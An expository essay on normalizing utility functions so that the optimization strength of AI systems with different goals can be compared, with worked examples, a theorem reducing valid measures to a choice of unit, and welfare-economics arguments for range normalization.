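# Normalizing utility functions to compare how hard different AI systems optimize

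## Utility scales and what it means to optimize hard

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might face, so that the agent's choices among gambles maximize the expected value of those numbers. Economists use them to describe households and firms, and AI researchers use them to describe the goals of artificial systems. An agent *optimizes* when it makes outcomes that rank high by its own utility function more likely than they would be otherwise. It optimizes *hard* when it makes them much more likely.

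The obvious measure of that degree is the expected utility the agent adds, but it can only compare agents with the same goal, because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. Comparing agents with different goals is like comparing Celsius and Fahrenheit readings without a conversion formula. We could work out the formula for temperature by putting both thermometers in the same water, but there is no equivalent test for utility functions. *Normalization* supplies a unit by adopting a rule that picks one function out of each family of equivalent ones. Welfare economists and philosophers of moral uncertainty devised most of the known rules for other purposes.

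People who study AI risk have reasons to compare how hard different systems optimize. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal pursuit as a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. They ask to what extent a system pursues a goal, whereas most earlier work asked which goal it pursues. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model what happens to human values when an agent with an imperfect copy of them gains optimizing power. Both projects need some account of how hard a system optimizes.

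### Where the numbers come from

Suppose an agent prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to none. We can't tell from this ranking alone how far vanilla is above nothing, but we can find out by offering the agent a choice between vanilla for certain and a ticket that yields chocolate with some probability and nothing otherwise. We vary the probability until the agent has no preference between them. If that happens at 0.625, vanilla's utility is 62.5% of the way from nothing to chocolate. So if nothing has utility 0 and chocolate has utility 8, vanilla has utility 0.625 × 8 = 5.

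These utilities come from Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, and they also determine the agent's other choices. The agent chooses vanilla over a coin flip between chocolate and nothing, which has an expected utility of 4, but it chooses a 70% chance of chocolate, which has an expected utility of 5.6, over vanilla.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in 1944 that the method works for any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions. Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook on game theory, gives four:

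- The agent can rank all gambles, without cycles.
- Between two gambles on the best and the worst outcome, the agent prefers the one with the better chance of the best.
- Every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst.
- Swapping one prize in a gamble for something equally good leaves the whole gamble as good as before.

If these conditions hold, a utility function exists. An interviewer can find it for *m* outcomes with at most *m* − 1 questions, one to rank the outcomes and then one gamble for each outcome between the best and the worst.

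Real people violate these conditions. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais surveyed people trained in probability and found that most preferred an 89% chance of $5 million to a 90% chance of $1 million. Most also preferred $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $5 million, a 10% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function fits both preferences. The first implies that the utility of $1 million is less than 89/90 of the way from the utility of nothing to the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it is more. Bonanno's textbook therefore presents expected utility as a theory of how people should choose rather than how they do.

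Another reason not to infer a system's goal directly from its behavior when measuring how hard it optimizes is that an agent whose choices define its utility function maximizes that function by construction. A system can fall short of a goal only if something else fixes the goal, such as a designer's specification, a stated objective, or a hypothesis under test. In the discussion below, each system's utility function is given in one of these ways, and the system need not contain any representation of it.

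### One agent, many utility functions

Doubling the ice-cream utilities and adding 3 gives nothing a utility of 3, vanilla 13 and chocolate 19. The coin flip is then worth 11, vanilla 13 and the 70% gamble 14.2, so the agent chooses as before. The same holds for every change from u to a·u + b with a greater than 0, called a *positive affine transformation*. Because the probabilities in a gamble sum to 1, each gamble's expected utility becomes a times its old value plus b, so the order of the gambles doesn't change.

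Conversely, two utility functions that represent the same preferences can differ *only* by such a transformation. Bonanno proves this by rescaling both functions so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the rescaled functions still assign different values to some outcome, say 0.6 and 0.5. A gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst has an expected utility of 0.6 on either scale. The agent would then be indifferent between the outcome and the gamble under the first function but strictly prefer the gamble under the second, which is impossible if both functions represent the same preferences. The rescaled functions must therefore be identical, so one can turn the first original function into the second by rescaling the first and then undoing the rescaling of the second.

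Only quantities that stay the same under every choice of a and b are meaningful. A ratio of utility differences is one, because subtracting removes b and dividing removes a. The step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla on both the old scale (3 over 5) and the new one (6 over 10), so that 60% is a fact about the agent. A single difference still depends on a. A single utility depends on both a and b, as does a ratio of two utilities; chocolate over vanilla was 8/5 on the old scale and is 19/13 on the new one. Arbital points out that there is also no invariant way to state how much utility an agent scored over its life, since doubling the answer would describe the same life equally well.

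### Default, achieved distribution and gain

To measure what a system accomplishes one needs to know what would have happened without it. Call the probabilities of the outcomes in that case the *default distribution*, p. Call their probabilities given what the system does the *achieved distribution*, q. The *gain* is the difference in expected utility:

gain = (expected utility under q) − (expected utility under p)

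Researchers choose different defaults. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and they add a separate set of transition probabilities for that case to the usual model of an environment. MacDermott and colleagues use uniformly random action as their zero. Cross and colleagues start from an initial probability distribution over states of the world and define an optimizer as a process that turns it into another distribution. An optimizer with no power leaves the distribution unchanged, and the expected value of the target never falls as power grows. The choice of default matters in practice because a robot arm that moves at random breaks more dishes than one that nobody has installed.

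The gain also depends on whose utility function goes into the formula. Marklund and colleagues evaluate outcomes by the human designer's preferences, so performance below the default counts as detrimental. Their mild example is a robot that knocks over a vase. The gain here uses the system's own goal instead. A system can have a large positive gain under its own utility function and a negative one under its designer's, which is what Cross and colleagues worry about.

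Replacing u with a·u + b changes a gain G to a·G. The constant b cancels in the subtraction because it appears in both expectations. Measuring from the default therefore removes the arbitrary zero of the utility scale but leaves its arbitrary unit.

For two systems with the same goal and the same default, the unit does no harm. Suppose a goal has two bad outcomes worth 0 and two good ones worth 10, all four equally likely by default, for an expected utility of 5. One system reaches a good outcome 95% of the time, which gives it an expected utility of 9.5 and a gain of 4.5. Another manages 70%, for an expected utility of 7 and a gain of 2. The first gain is 2.25 times the second. Multiply all the utilities by 100 and the gains become 450 and 200, with the ratio still at 2.25. It has to be, since it is a ratio of utility differences within one function. (The ratio of the expected utilities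 themselves, 9.5 to 7, would shift as soon as someone added a constant.)

Getting 2.25 times the gain does not necessarily mean 2.25 times the *effort* or *skill*. The last few percentage points of reliability may be far harder to achieve than the first, and the gain measures only what the system got. But people can compute the ratio and agree on it without a normalization. If the defaults differ, the ratio is still unitless, but it compares improvements on two different starting points.

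### Different goals

The multipliers don't cancel when the systems have different goals, because each utility function has its own multiplier and the two are independent. One system's gain can be multiplied by any positive number while the other's stays fixed, so the ratio between two positive gains can take any positive value.

The following numerical example illustrates this and will also serve as a test for the proposed scales. System A has the goal just described, like a game-playing program with two ways to lose and two ways to win. System B is more like a delivery planner, for which a lost parcel is worth 0, a parcel that arrives a day late is worth 6, one that arrives an hour late is worth 8, and one that arrives on time is worth 10. For each system, all four outcomes are equally likely by default.

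| Outcome, from worst to best | Default probability | Utility for A | Probability A achieves | Utility for B | Probability B achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 0.025 | 6 | 0 |
| Third | 0.25 | 10 | 0.475 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 10 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.75 |

A's expected utility rises from 5 to 9.5, a gain of 4.5. B's default is higher, (0 + 6 + 8 + 10)/4 = 6, and it also reaches 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5, a gain of 3.5. On these figures, A seems to optimize harder.

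Multiplying B's utilities by 100 makes them 0, 600, 800 and 1,000. B's expected utility then rises from 600 to 950, a gain of 350, which is almost 78 times A's gain of 4.5. Yet the planner still sends the same vans to the same doors and would accept and refuse the same gambles. Dividing the original utilities by 100 would instead shrink B's gain to 0.035, again without changing its behavior, so comparing raw gains doesn't show which system optimizes harder.

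Comparing 4.5 with 3.5 would be meaningful if the distance from worst to best outcome counted as equal for the two systems. The preferences of A and B do not imply this rule, so someone has to adopt and defend it. The comparison seemed meaningful without it because both functions happened to run from 0 to 10.

The same mistake can go unnoticed in more elaborate measures. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that always walks toward a piece of cheese. A standard technique predicts the mouse's moves by giving each move a probability that rises exponentially with its utility, and one might measure how strongly the mouse pursues cheese by how well the prediction fits. With utilities of +1 for cheese and −1 for none, the score is −0.13, where 0 would be a perfect fit. Doubling the utilities changes the score to −0.018, so the mouse appears to pursue the doubled utility more strongly,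 even though its moves are the same. Their own measure avoids this by fitting how sharply the probabilities rise with utility to the behavior, and they formally require that a measure not depend on the utility scale.

A similar ambiguity affects k, which Cross and colleagues call optimizing power, in their main example of an optimizer. That optimizer multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the agent's value function, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because only the product k·g matters, an agent with power 2 and value function g behaves exactly like one with power 1 and value function 2g. Comparing k between agents with different goals therefore requires first fixing the scale of their value functions. Cross and colleagues' definition of catastrophe does not depend on this scale, because it concerns the limit as k grows without bound, where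 a constant factor makes no difference. They do need a common scale to measure how closely an agent's values match human ones. In one version of the model they assume it, and in another they set the value of the worst state to 0 and the best to 1 for both the agent and humans.

### An older problem with a different purpose

Economists ran into the problem that a utility function's unit is arbitrary when they tried to compare utilities between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who chooses between coffee and tea, and Bob, who chooses between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between her options matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between his options matters to Bob. But anyone who wants to add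 up the satisfaction of people's preferences, as a utilitarian might, has to make such claims.

The same problem arises in moral philosophy when someone is unsure which moral theory is true. Halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism, but refusing to do so is wrong under total utilitarianism. Someone who gives some credence to both theories and wants to maximize expected moral value needs to know which wrong is greater. Several philosophers hold that such comparisons are never, or almost never, possible.

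In both fields the aim is to combine several goals into one decision, and the unit chosen for each goal sets its weight. If Bob's unit is made large enough, the group drinks what Bob likes. Economists and philosophers can therefore defend a unit by arguing that it gives each person or theory a fair influence on the outcome. Systems A and B are not making a joint decision. A rule that would treat their goals fairly in a vote might still rank the systems incorrectly by how hard they optimize, so anyone who uses it to measure optimization needs a separate argument for that use.

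## Why a utility-based measure of optimization amounts to choosing a scale

Multiplying B's utilities by 100 changed its gain but not its behavior, so a usable measure has to cancel the multiplier. Researchers who wanted a theory of optimization modelled on Claude Shannon's theory of information started by listing six formal requirements for a measure, then worked out which formulas meet them. They assumed a finite list of outcomes and a number M(p, q, u) that depends only on the default distribution p, the achieved distribution q and the utility function u. They proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is an expected utility on some chosen scale.

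### Six requirements

1. Small changes in p, q or u change M only a little (continuity).
2. Multiplying u by a positive number leaves M as it was (invariance to scaling).
3. Adding a constant to u leaves M as it was (invariance to translation).
4. M is zero whenever p and q have the same expected utility.
5. For a given p and u, a higher expected utility under q always means a higher M (strict monotonicity).
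6. If a system achieves q1 with probability λ and q2 otherwise, its M is λ times the M of q1 plus (1 − λ) times the M of q2 (linearity in the achieved distribution).

Continuity matters because in practice p, q and u are all estimates, and a measure that jumps can turn a small error into a large one. But a measure based only on the order of the outcomes can't be continuous. If the third-best outcome gradually improves until it ties with the second-best, the order changes suddenly, and so does the measure.

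The two invariances reflect that u and a·u + b describe the same preferences. One might reply that the multiplier a affects how some systems behave, such as the exponential optimizer of Cross and colleagues. And if all the systems being compared already measure their goals in a common unit, such as dollars, discarding it loses information.

Under the fourth requirement, a system gets no credit for shifting probability between outcomes without raising expected utility. A trading program that turns a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 10 into a certain 5 would therefore score zero, even though this may have taken a lot of skill.

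Strict monotonicity rules out trivial measures, such as one that gives +1 for every positive gain and −1 for every negative one. The objection is that it gives higher scores to more desirable results, even when they are easier to achieve. For example, a prospector would count as optimizing harder by picking up a large nugget lying by the road than by digging for months to reach a smaller one.

Linearity makes it possible to score each outcome separately and then average the scores, just as Shannon's entropy averages the information in individual messages. It also means that the last few percentage points of reliability add no more to the score than the first few, however much harder they are to achieve. Linearity is the most doubtful of the six assumptions, and the proof relies on it most.

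Linearity is a different assumption from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses the preference between them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) calls that axiom "often the most controversial", because of findings like Allais's. Someone who rejects independence has no utility function of the required kind, so there is no gain to measure. But accepting independence doesn't require accepting linearity, because an agent's preferences between gambles don't determine how much credit it deserves for achieving them.

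### The theorem

A measure meets all six requirements exactly when it works as follows. It picks one representative, v, from the family of functions equivalent to u, such that the expected value of v under the default is 0. The score is the expected value of v under the achieved distribution. The choice of v may depend on p, but must vary continuously with p and with the agent's preferences.

The proof starts from linearity. Let f(x) be the score for bringing about outcome x with certainty. Every achieved distribution is a mixture of such certainties, so

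M(p, q, u) = the sum over all outcomes x of q(x)·f(x).

The score is therefore the expected value of f, which assigns a number to each outcome just as a utility function does.

The next step is to show that f ranks distributions in the same order as u. If two distributions differ in expected utility, this is what strict monotonicity says. If they have the same expected utility, they must also have the same score. Suppose instead that q1 scored higher than q2. Shifting a sliver of q2's probability to the best outcome would give q2 the higher expected utility, and hence the higher score. But by linearity a thin enough sliver moves the score by less than the gap between them, which is a contradiction. (If both distributions already have the highest possible expected utility, shifting a sliver of q1 to the worst outcome leads to the same contradiction.)

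Two functions that rank all distributions alike can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so f = a·u + b for some positive a. Bonanno's argument for this result is above, and Li has formalized the result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

The fourth requirement determines b. A system that leaves the default unchanged scores zero, so a times the expected utility under p, plus b, must equal 0. Solving for b and substituting gives M = a × gain.

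The invariances then determine how a responds to changes of scale. Doubling u doubles the gain, and since M must not change, a must halve. Adding a constant to u changes neither the gain nor a. Writing s(p, u) for 1/a gives

M(p, q, u) = gain / s(p, u),

where s is positive, varies continuously, ignores added constants and doubles when u doubles. Conversely, any s with these properties produces a measure that meets all six requirements. So M is a normalized score, and s is its unit.

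The two descriptions give the same value for System A. If the unit is the distance from the worst to the best outcome, which is 10, the representative v is (u − 5)/10. It assigns −0.5 to A's two bad outcomes and 0.5 to its two good ones. A reaches a good outcome 95% of the time, so its expected v is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, which equals its gain of 4.5 divided by 10.

### What the requirements leave open

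The unit can depend on the default and the goal, but not on what the system achieves. Two systems with the same goal and default therefore share a unit, so the ratio of their scores equals the ratio of their gains under every measure that meets the requirements.

The requirements do not constrain how scores compare between systems with different goals. Any valid unit can be multiplied by a factor that depends only on the agent's preferences and falls smoothly from 100 at B's preferences to 1 at A's. The result is another valid unit, which divides B's score by 100 and leaves A's unchanged.

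Three candidates for s are the range of utility from worst to best outcome, the standard deviation of utility under the default, and the distance from the default's expected utility to the best achievable. All three stay the same when a constant is added to the utilities and double when the utilities double, but the choice among them can change which system counts as optimizing harder. With the range as the unit, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.35, but with the standard deviation, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.94. The second and third candidates are zero, and so unusable as units, if the default guarantees the best outcome. Giving every outcome a positive default probability, as Cross and colleagues do, prevents this.

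Other natural choices of scale fail. The utility difference between two named outcomes, such as a tidy room and an untidy one, is negative for a system that prefers the untidy room, so that system's score would fall as it got more of what it wanted. Alex Altair's proposal to divide by the size of the default's expected utility fails because adding a constant to the utility function changes the divisor.

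We could narrow the choice further by requiring scores to add up, as Shannon did for the information in two independent events. The score for moving from p to q plus the score for moving from q to r would then have to equal the score for moving from p to r. The gains already add up this way, but the scores do so only if both steps have the same unit, so s can't depend on the default. The range meets this requirement. The other two candidates don't, though a standard deviation calculated with fixed weights would. Whether that counts against them is debatable, because someone who thinks the last steps toward a goal are the hardest will want the unit to shrink as the starting point improves.

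### Why indifferent goals have to go

The theorem has a flaw if it covers every utility function, because no measure then meets all six requirements. Dividing A's utilities by 10, then by 100, then by 1,000, and so on doesn't change A's preferences, so by invariance to scaling its score stays the same, say 0.45. But the utilities of all four outcomes approach 0, and a system that assigns 0 to every outcome doesn't care what happens. By continuity, this indifferent system must also score 0.45, but by the fourth requirement it must score zero, since all distributions have the same expected utility for it.

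Dropping the fourth requirement doesn't help. The utilities of a system with the opposite goal approach 0 in the same way, so continuity would force the two goals to have equal scores for every achieved distribution, which strict monotonicity forbids.

We can fix this by excluding utility functions that give every outcome the same value. Economists have had to exclude them for other reasons. Schenone (2020), in *Final topology for preference spaces*, studied rankings without gambles and found that total indifference, if allowed, lies arbitrarily close to every other preference and in effect collapses them all to a single point. Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015), in *Geometry on the Utility Space*, found the same problem for expected utility and concluded that the indifferent case "must be excluded". The remaining preferences form a sphere. With four outcomes, as in the example of A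 and B, this is the two-dimensional surface of a ball.

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1983) keeps total indifference by a different method. It rescales every other utility function to run from 0 to 1, then adds indifference as a separate point, with utility 0 for every outcome. No rescaled function is close to that point, so a measure could give the indifferent system a score of zero and still be continuous.

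Either repair restores the theorem with little loss, since a system that is indifferent to everything has nothing to optimize. But the scores of *nearly* indifferent systems are still sensitive to small errors in their utilities. If a system's four utilities are 5, 5, 5 and 5.01, it can score as high for reaching the last outcome as it would if the gap were large. If the extra 0.01 is an estimation error, that score is meaningless, and a slightly different error could have made another outcome appear best.

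### The same form in the theory of standardization

People who evaluate research have a similar problem. Mathematicians publish much less than experimental physicists, so a university can't compare the two departments by counting papers. In *How to standardize (if you must)*, D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) asked what any reasonable conversion of such figures to a common scale must look like.

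Their method describes each group of figures by a few summary statistics and treats groups with the same statistics as equivalent. The conversion has to satisfy four conditions:

- After conversion, all groups have the same values of the chosen statistics.
- Within equivalent groups, a higher raw figure gets a higher converted one.
- Figures that are already on the standard scale stay as they are.
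- Within a group, larger raw differences remain larger after conversion.

They consider statistics of two kinds, both of which scale with the data. Location statistics, such as the mean or the maximum, rise by 5 when every figure rises by 5. Dispersion statistics, such as the range or the standard deviation, don't change. If a conversion uses at least two statistics that do not duplicate one another, it must use exactly two, and apart from constants it has the form

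(raw figure − location) / dispersion.

A third statistic would violate one of the conditions. This closely resembles the result for optimization, with the default's expected utility as the location and s as the dispersion. The range and the standard deviation can both serve as s. So can the distance from the default to the best outcome if all outcomes are equally likely by default, because that distance is then the maximum minus the mean, which is a dispersion statistic. Groups whose figures are all equal are again excluded because their dispersion is zero. The theorem doesn't cover percentile ranks because they don't preserve the order of differences.

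The agreement is informative because the two proofs start from different assumptions. D'Agostino and Ghiselli Ricci assume nothing about probabilities or linearity in them, and derive a straight-line formula from the condition on differences. Someone who distrusts the sixth requirement but wants differences in utility to keep their order will therefore get the same kind of formula for scoring single outcomes. Their theorem also leaves the choice of statistics to the user. It permits some conversions that use only one statistic, such as dividing citation counts by their mean. That works for citations because zero citations means the same in every field, but utility has no such natural zero.

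### Bad news, or a smaller question

The researchers who proved the theorem about optimization were disappointed by it. Besides their six formal requirements, they had an informal seventh, that the measure should be interesting and not behave strangely. They hoped for a new quantity that would be related to utility as information is to probability, and would reveal things that are hard to see in terms of utility. Instead they got expected utility with a different zero and unit. They thought some subtle choice of s might still be interesting, but considered the theorem moderately strong evidence against it.

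That verdict is fair for the search for a new concept, but the theorem is useful for comparing systems with different goals. It reduces an open-ended search among functions of p, q and u to a single choice of unit, and it shows that every proposal of this kind requires that choice, however elaborate its formula.

The theorem doesn't determine which scale to choose, and mathematical elegance is a poor reason to choose one. Durand and colleagues looked for the most natural way to measure distances between preferences. For four or more options, they proved that only one measure meets two conditions, up to a constant factor. The measure must treat all options alike, and someone whose preferences move to another person's by the shortest path must keep every opinion the two already share. The result corresponds to utilities with a mean of zero and squares that sum to 1, which is variance normalization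 with equal weights, apart from a constant. Yet Durand and colleagues warn against using this scale to compare people. If moving from one candidate to another raises one voter's utility by 0.71 on this scale and lowers another's by 0.35, it doesn't follow that the first voter gains more than the second loses.

### Three ways out

To compare systems with different goals, one can keep all six requirements and justify a choice of unit for utility. Cross and colleagues in effect do this with their 0-to-1 scale, which lets them say that the human and agent values of a state differ by more than some tolerance, such as 0.1.

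A second option is to give up linearity. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues described earlier does this. It scores a system by how much better the fitted prediction does than the assumption that the system acts at random. A mouse that moves at random finds the cheese half the time and scores 0. One that always finds it scores 0.69, and one that finds it 80% of the time scores 0.19. Finding it 80% of the time is the same as always finding it with probability 0.6 and moving at random otherwise, so a linear measure would give 0.6 × 0.69, or about 0.41. Their measure needs no outside unit, but it also violates strict monotonicity, because a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. A proposal by Scott Garrabrant, based on the smallest change to the default that would do as well, is also nonlinear but meets the other five requirements.

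The third option is to ignore the sizes of utility differences and keep only the order of the outcomes, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's bits of optimization do. This removes the unit problem, because rescaling utilities doesn't change the order. But a small improvement and an enormous one then count the same if they are equally unlikely by default.

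## Range normalization: worst outcome 0, best outcome 1

Range normalization treats the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes as the same for every system. A system's score is its gain in utility divided by that difference, which gives the 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B found above.

Economists call this the zero-one rule. Fleurbaey and Zuber (*Fair Utilitarianism*, 2021) trace it back at least to 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan. They say critics have attacked it almost as often as others have proposed it.

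Range normalization is practical because it needs only the system's preferences, with no default and no weights on outcomes. Like every normalization, it also stops anyone from inflating a score by multiplying the utilities by a large number. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as a reason to normalize when people report their own utilities, since otherwise one person could overshadow the rest by reporting enormous ones. The case for using the range in particular comes from welfare economics, where several sets of axioms permit only this rule.

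### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the members of a group disagree about gambles, and the group needs a ranking of its own. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what that ranking must look like. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it with these assumptions:

- Each member's preferences satisfy the conditions for expected utility, and so do the group's.
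- If no member prefers gamble t to gamble r, then neither does the group. If, in addition, some member prefers r to t, so does the group.
- For each member there are two gambles between which only that member has a preference.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant.

If two gambles give every member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. If we mix two gambles half and half, each member's expected utility is the average of its values for the two gambles, and so is the group's. Other mixtures give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property, and the second assumption makes the weights positive.

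The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the units. If the group's utility is Alice's plus twice Bob's, then after doubling Bob's numbers, Alice's utility plus Bob's gives the same group ranking.

Harsanyi's assumptions allow any positive weights, even ones that depend on what the members want. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a group could nearly ignore someone whose tastes it considers bad, or give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's. *Relative utilitarianism* removes this freedom by giving every member a utility function that runs from 0 to 1 and adding these functions with equal weights.

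### Axioms that fix the weights

Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows with an example why this condition is too strict for comparing strengths of preference. One person assigns utilities of 1 and 0 to two options, and another assigns them 0 and 1. Both assign the same utility α to a third option. If α is close to 1, the third option looks like an excellent compromise, and if α is close to 0, it looks like the worst choice for the group. But each person ranks the three options in the same order for every α between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking in both cases.

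Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that any meaningful comparison between people has to violate Arrow's condition, because the only evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's is how each of them ranks the two options relative to others. They call an option *redundant* if some gamble over the remaining options is exactly as good for everybody. Their weaker condition requires only that the group's ranking of the remaining options not depend on what people think of the redundant ones. Together with weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions, this leaves relative utilitarianism as the only possible rule. Brandl extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities, where the group averages their beliefs and adds up their zero-one utilities.

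Börgers and Choo reach the same rule by a simpler proof that shows what the condition on redundant options does. They imagine an observer who watches a planner choose for a group. If we shift a little probability from Alice's worst outcome to her best, how much must we shift from Bob's best to his worst to leave the planner indifferent? The answer is the planner's trade-off rate between Alice and Bob, and the planner's choices reveal it. Börgers and Choo then impose three conditions on these rates:

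- The rate between Alice and Bob depends only on their own preferences, not on Carol's. In a group of at least three, it follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's preferences.
- The rates stay the same if Alice changes her mind only about a redundant outcome. Such a change moves one outcome up or down while others remain her best and her worst. A chain of these changes leads from any set of preferences to any other, so Alice's weight can't depend on her preferences at all.
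- The planner treats everyone alike, so the weights are equal.

The planner must therefore trade probabilities one for one. The proof that the required preferences exist needs more than six times as many outcomes as people, a technical restriction. Börgers and Choo call their approach "positive, not normative", meaning that they describe a planner who behaves this way without arguing that anyone should.

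### Strength of preference as a probability

Karni and Weymark keep Harsanyi's setting, with a single set of preferences, and add one axiom. The axiom relies on a definition of strength of preference that is also the simplest way to interpret the range-normalized score.

For any gamble r, a person is indifferent between r and some gamble that gives their best outcome with probability Φ(r) and their worst outcome otherwise. The strength of their preference for r over another gamble t is Φ(r) − Φ(t). In the ice-cream example, vanilla was as good as a 62.5% chance of chocolate and a 37.5% chance of nothing, so the preference for vanilla over nothing has strength 0.625 and the preference for chocolate over vanilla has strength 0.375. Φ is also the person's zero-one utility function, so measuring strength this way is equivalent to range normalization.

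The axiom, which they call impartiality, covers conflicts between two people. Suppose Alice prefers r to t exactly as strongly as Bob prefers t to r, and everyone else is indifferent. Then the group must be indifferent as well. Let d be the strength of both preferences. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility for r minus its utility for t is

(Alice's weight × d) − (Bob's weight × d).

Indifference makes this zero, so the weights are equal. The same argument works for every pair of people.

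We also need to show that such a conflict exists. By Harsanyi's third assumption, there is a pair of gambles that only Alice cares about and another that only Bob cares about. If Alice's preference is stronger, we replace her better gamble with a mix of her two gambles, chosen so that the strengths match. One coin flip then chooses between Alice's better gamble and Bob's worse one, and another chooses between her worse gamble and his better one. Alice prefers the first coin flip exactly as strongly as Bob prefers the second, and everyone else is indifferent between them.

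All of this is a theorem except the claim that preferences of equal strength by this definition deserve equal weight. Alice's preferences show what chance of her worst outcome she would accept for the sake of her best, but not how bad her worst outcome is for her compared with how bad Bob's is for him. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this claim is a value judgment. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

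They also admit that other measures of strength would respect the same preferences, such as the square root of the difference for one person and its cube for another. They defend their own measure by saying that probabilities are a natural way to measure intensity, that the resulting utilities are easy to compute, and that two equally strong claims stay equally strong when we dilute both gambles in the same way. They call these arguments contentious.

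Marchant's *Utilitarianism without individual utilities* shows how close the assumption can be to the conclusion. He starts from a family of utilitarian rules that leaves the units partly open and adds a condition about two voters. If each voter's best option is the other's worst, the rule must choose both options or neither. This must hold wherever the voters place the remaining options, so the two ranges must always cancel, which in effect assumes that everyone's range counts the same.

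### What the score means for one system

Systems A and B have no competing claims, so impartiality is no reason to treat their ranges as equal. But the definition of strength still applies to each system. By A's own goal, its default outcome is as good as a 50% chance of its best outcome and a 50% chance of its worst. The outcome A achieves is as good as a 95% chance of the best and a 5% chance of the worst, so A gained 45 percentage points. B gained 35 points, from 60% to 95%. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change either gain. Comparing the gains still relies on the convention that a percentage point counts as the same amount of optimization for both systems.

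The condition on redundant outcomes also has a counterpart for a single system, where every intermediate outcome is redundant because it is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst. The counterpart requires the unit to stay the same when an intermediate outcome moves up or down between the two extremes. Börgers and Choo's chain of changes then shows that, for any given default, the unit has to be a fixed multiple of the range. This requirement is strong, because it gives the same unit to a goal with many good outcomes and one terrible one as to a goal with the same range whose outcomes are spread evenly.

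A better argument for the range is that it ties the score to something an observer can measure without knowing the goal. The *total variation distance* between the default p and the achieved distribution q is the amount of probability that the system moves from some outcomes to others:

TV(p, q) = the sum of q(x) − p(x) over the outcomes x that became more likely.

The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between p and q in the probability of any event, and a range-normalized score can never exceed it. The score is the sum over all outcomes of (q(x) − p(x))·v(x), where v is the system's utility function rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An outcome that became more likely adds at most the probability it gained, because v is at most 1, and one that became less likely adds at most zero, because v is never negative. The score is therefore at most the total probability gained,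 which equals TV(p, q).

A system's score is the amount of probability it moves times the average improvement, as a share of the range, so the average improvement determines how close the score gets to this limit. A raises the probability of each good outcome by 0.225, so it moves 0.45 in total, all from a worst outcome to a best one. Its score is therefore 0.45, which reaches the limit. B moves 0.5, all to on-time delivery. Half of this comes from lost parcels, an improvement of the full range, and half comes from parcels that would have arrived a day late, an improvement of 0.4 of the range. The average improvement is 0.7, so B's score is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, lower than A's even though B moves more probability.

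If the default gives the worst outcome a nonzero probability, the range is also the smallest unit that guarantees a score no greater than the probability moved. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the best gains 0.01 × the range, so dividing by any smaller unit would give a score above 0.01. For example, the standard deviation is smaller than the range, and dividing by it gives A a score of 0.90 for moving 0.45 of the probability.

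The limit is useful when the goal is uncertain. If a system changes no event's probability by more than 2 percentage points, its score is at most 0.02, whatever goal is attributed to it. A high score therefore always reflects a large effect on the world. A low score can also result from a good default, which leaves less room for improvement. A planner that delivered every parcel on time would raise B's expected utility from 6 to 10 and score 0.40, still less than A, which fails 5% of the time.

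### An outcome that never happens

Suppose B's designer adds a fifth outcome to its goal, a fatal crash worth −90, which has no chance of happening either by default or under B's plans. B behaves the same and still gains 3.5, but its range grows from 10 to 100, so its score falls from 0.35 to 0.035. A's score was 1.3 times B's and is now almost 13 times B's. A designer could also raise a system's score tenfold just by leaving a remote disaster out of the description of its goal.

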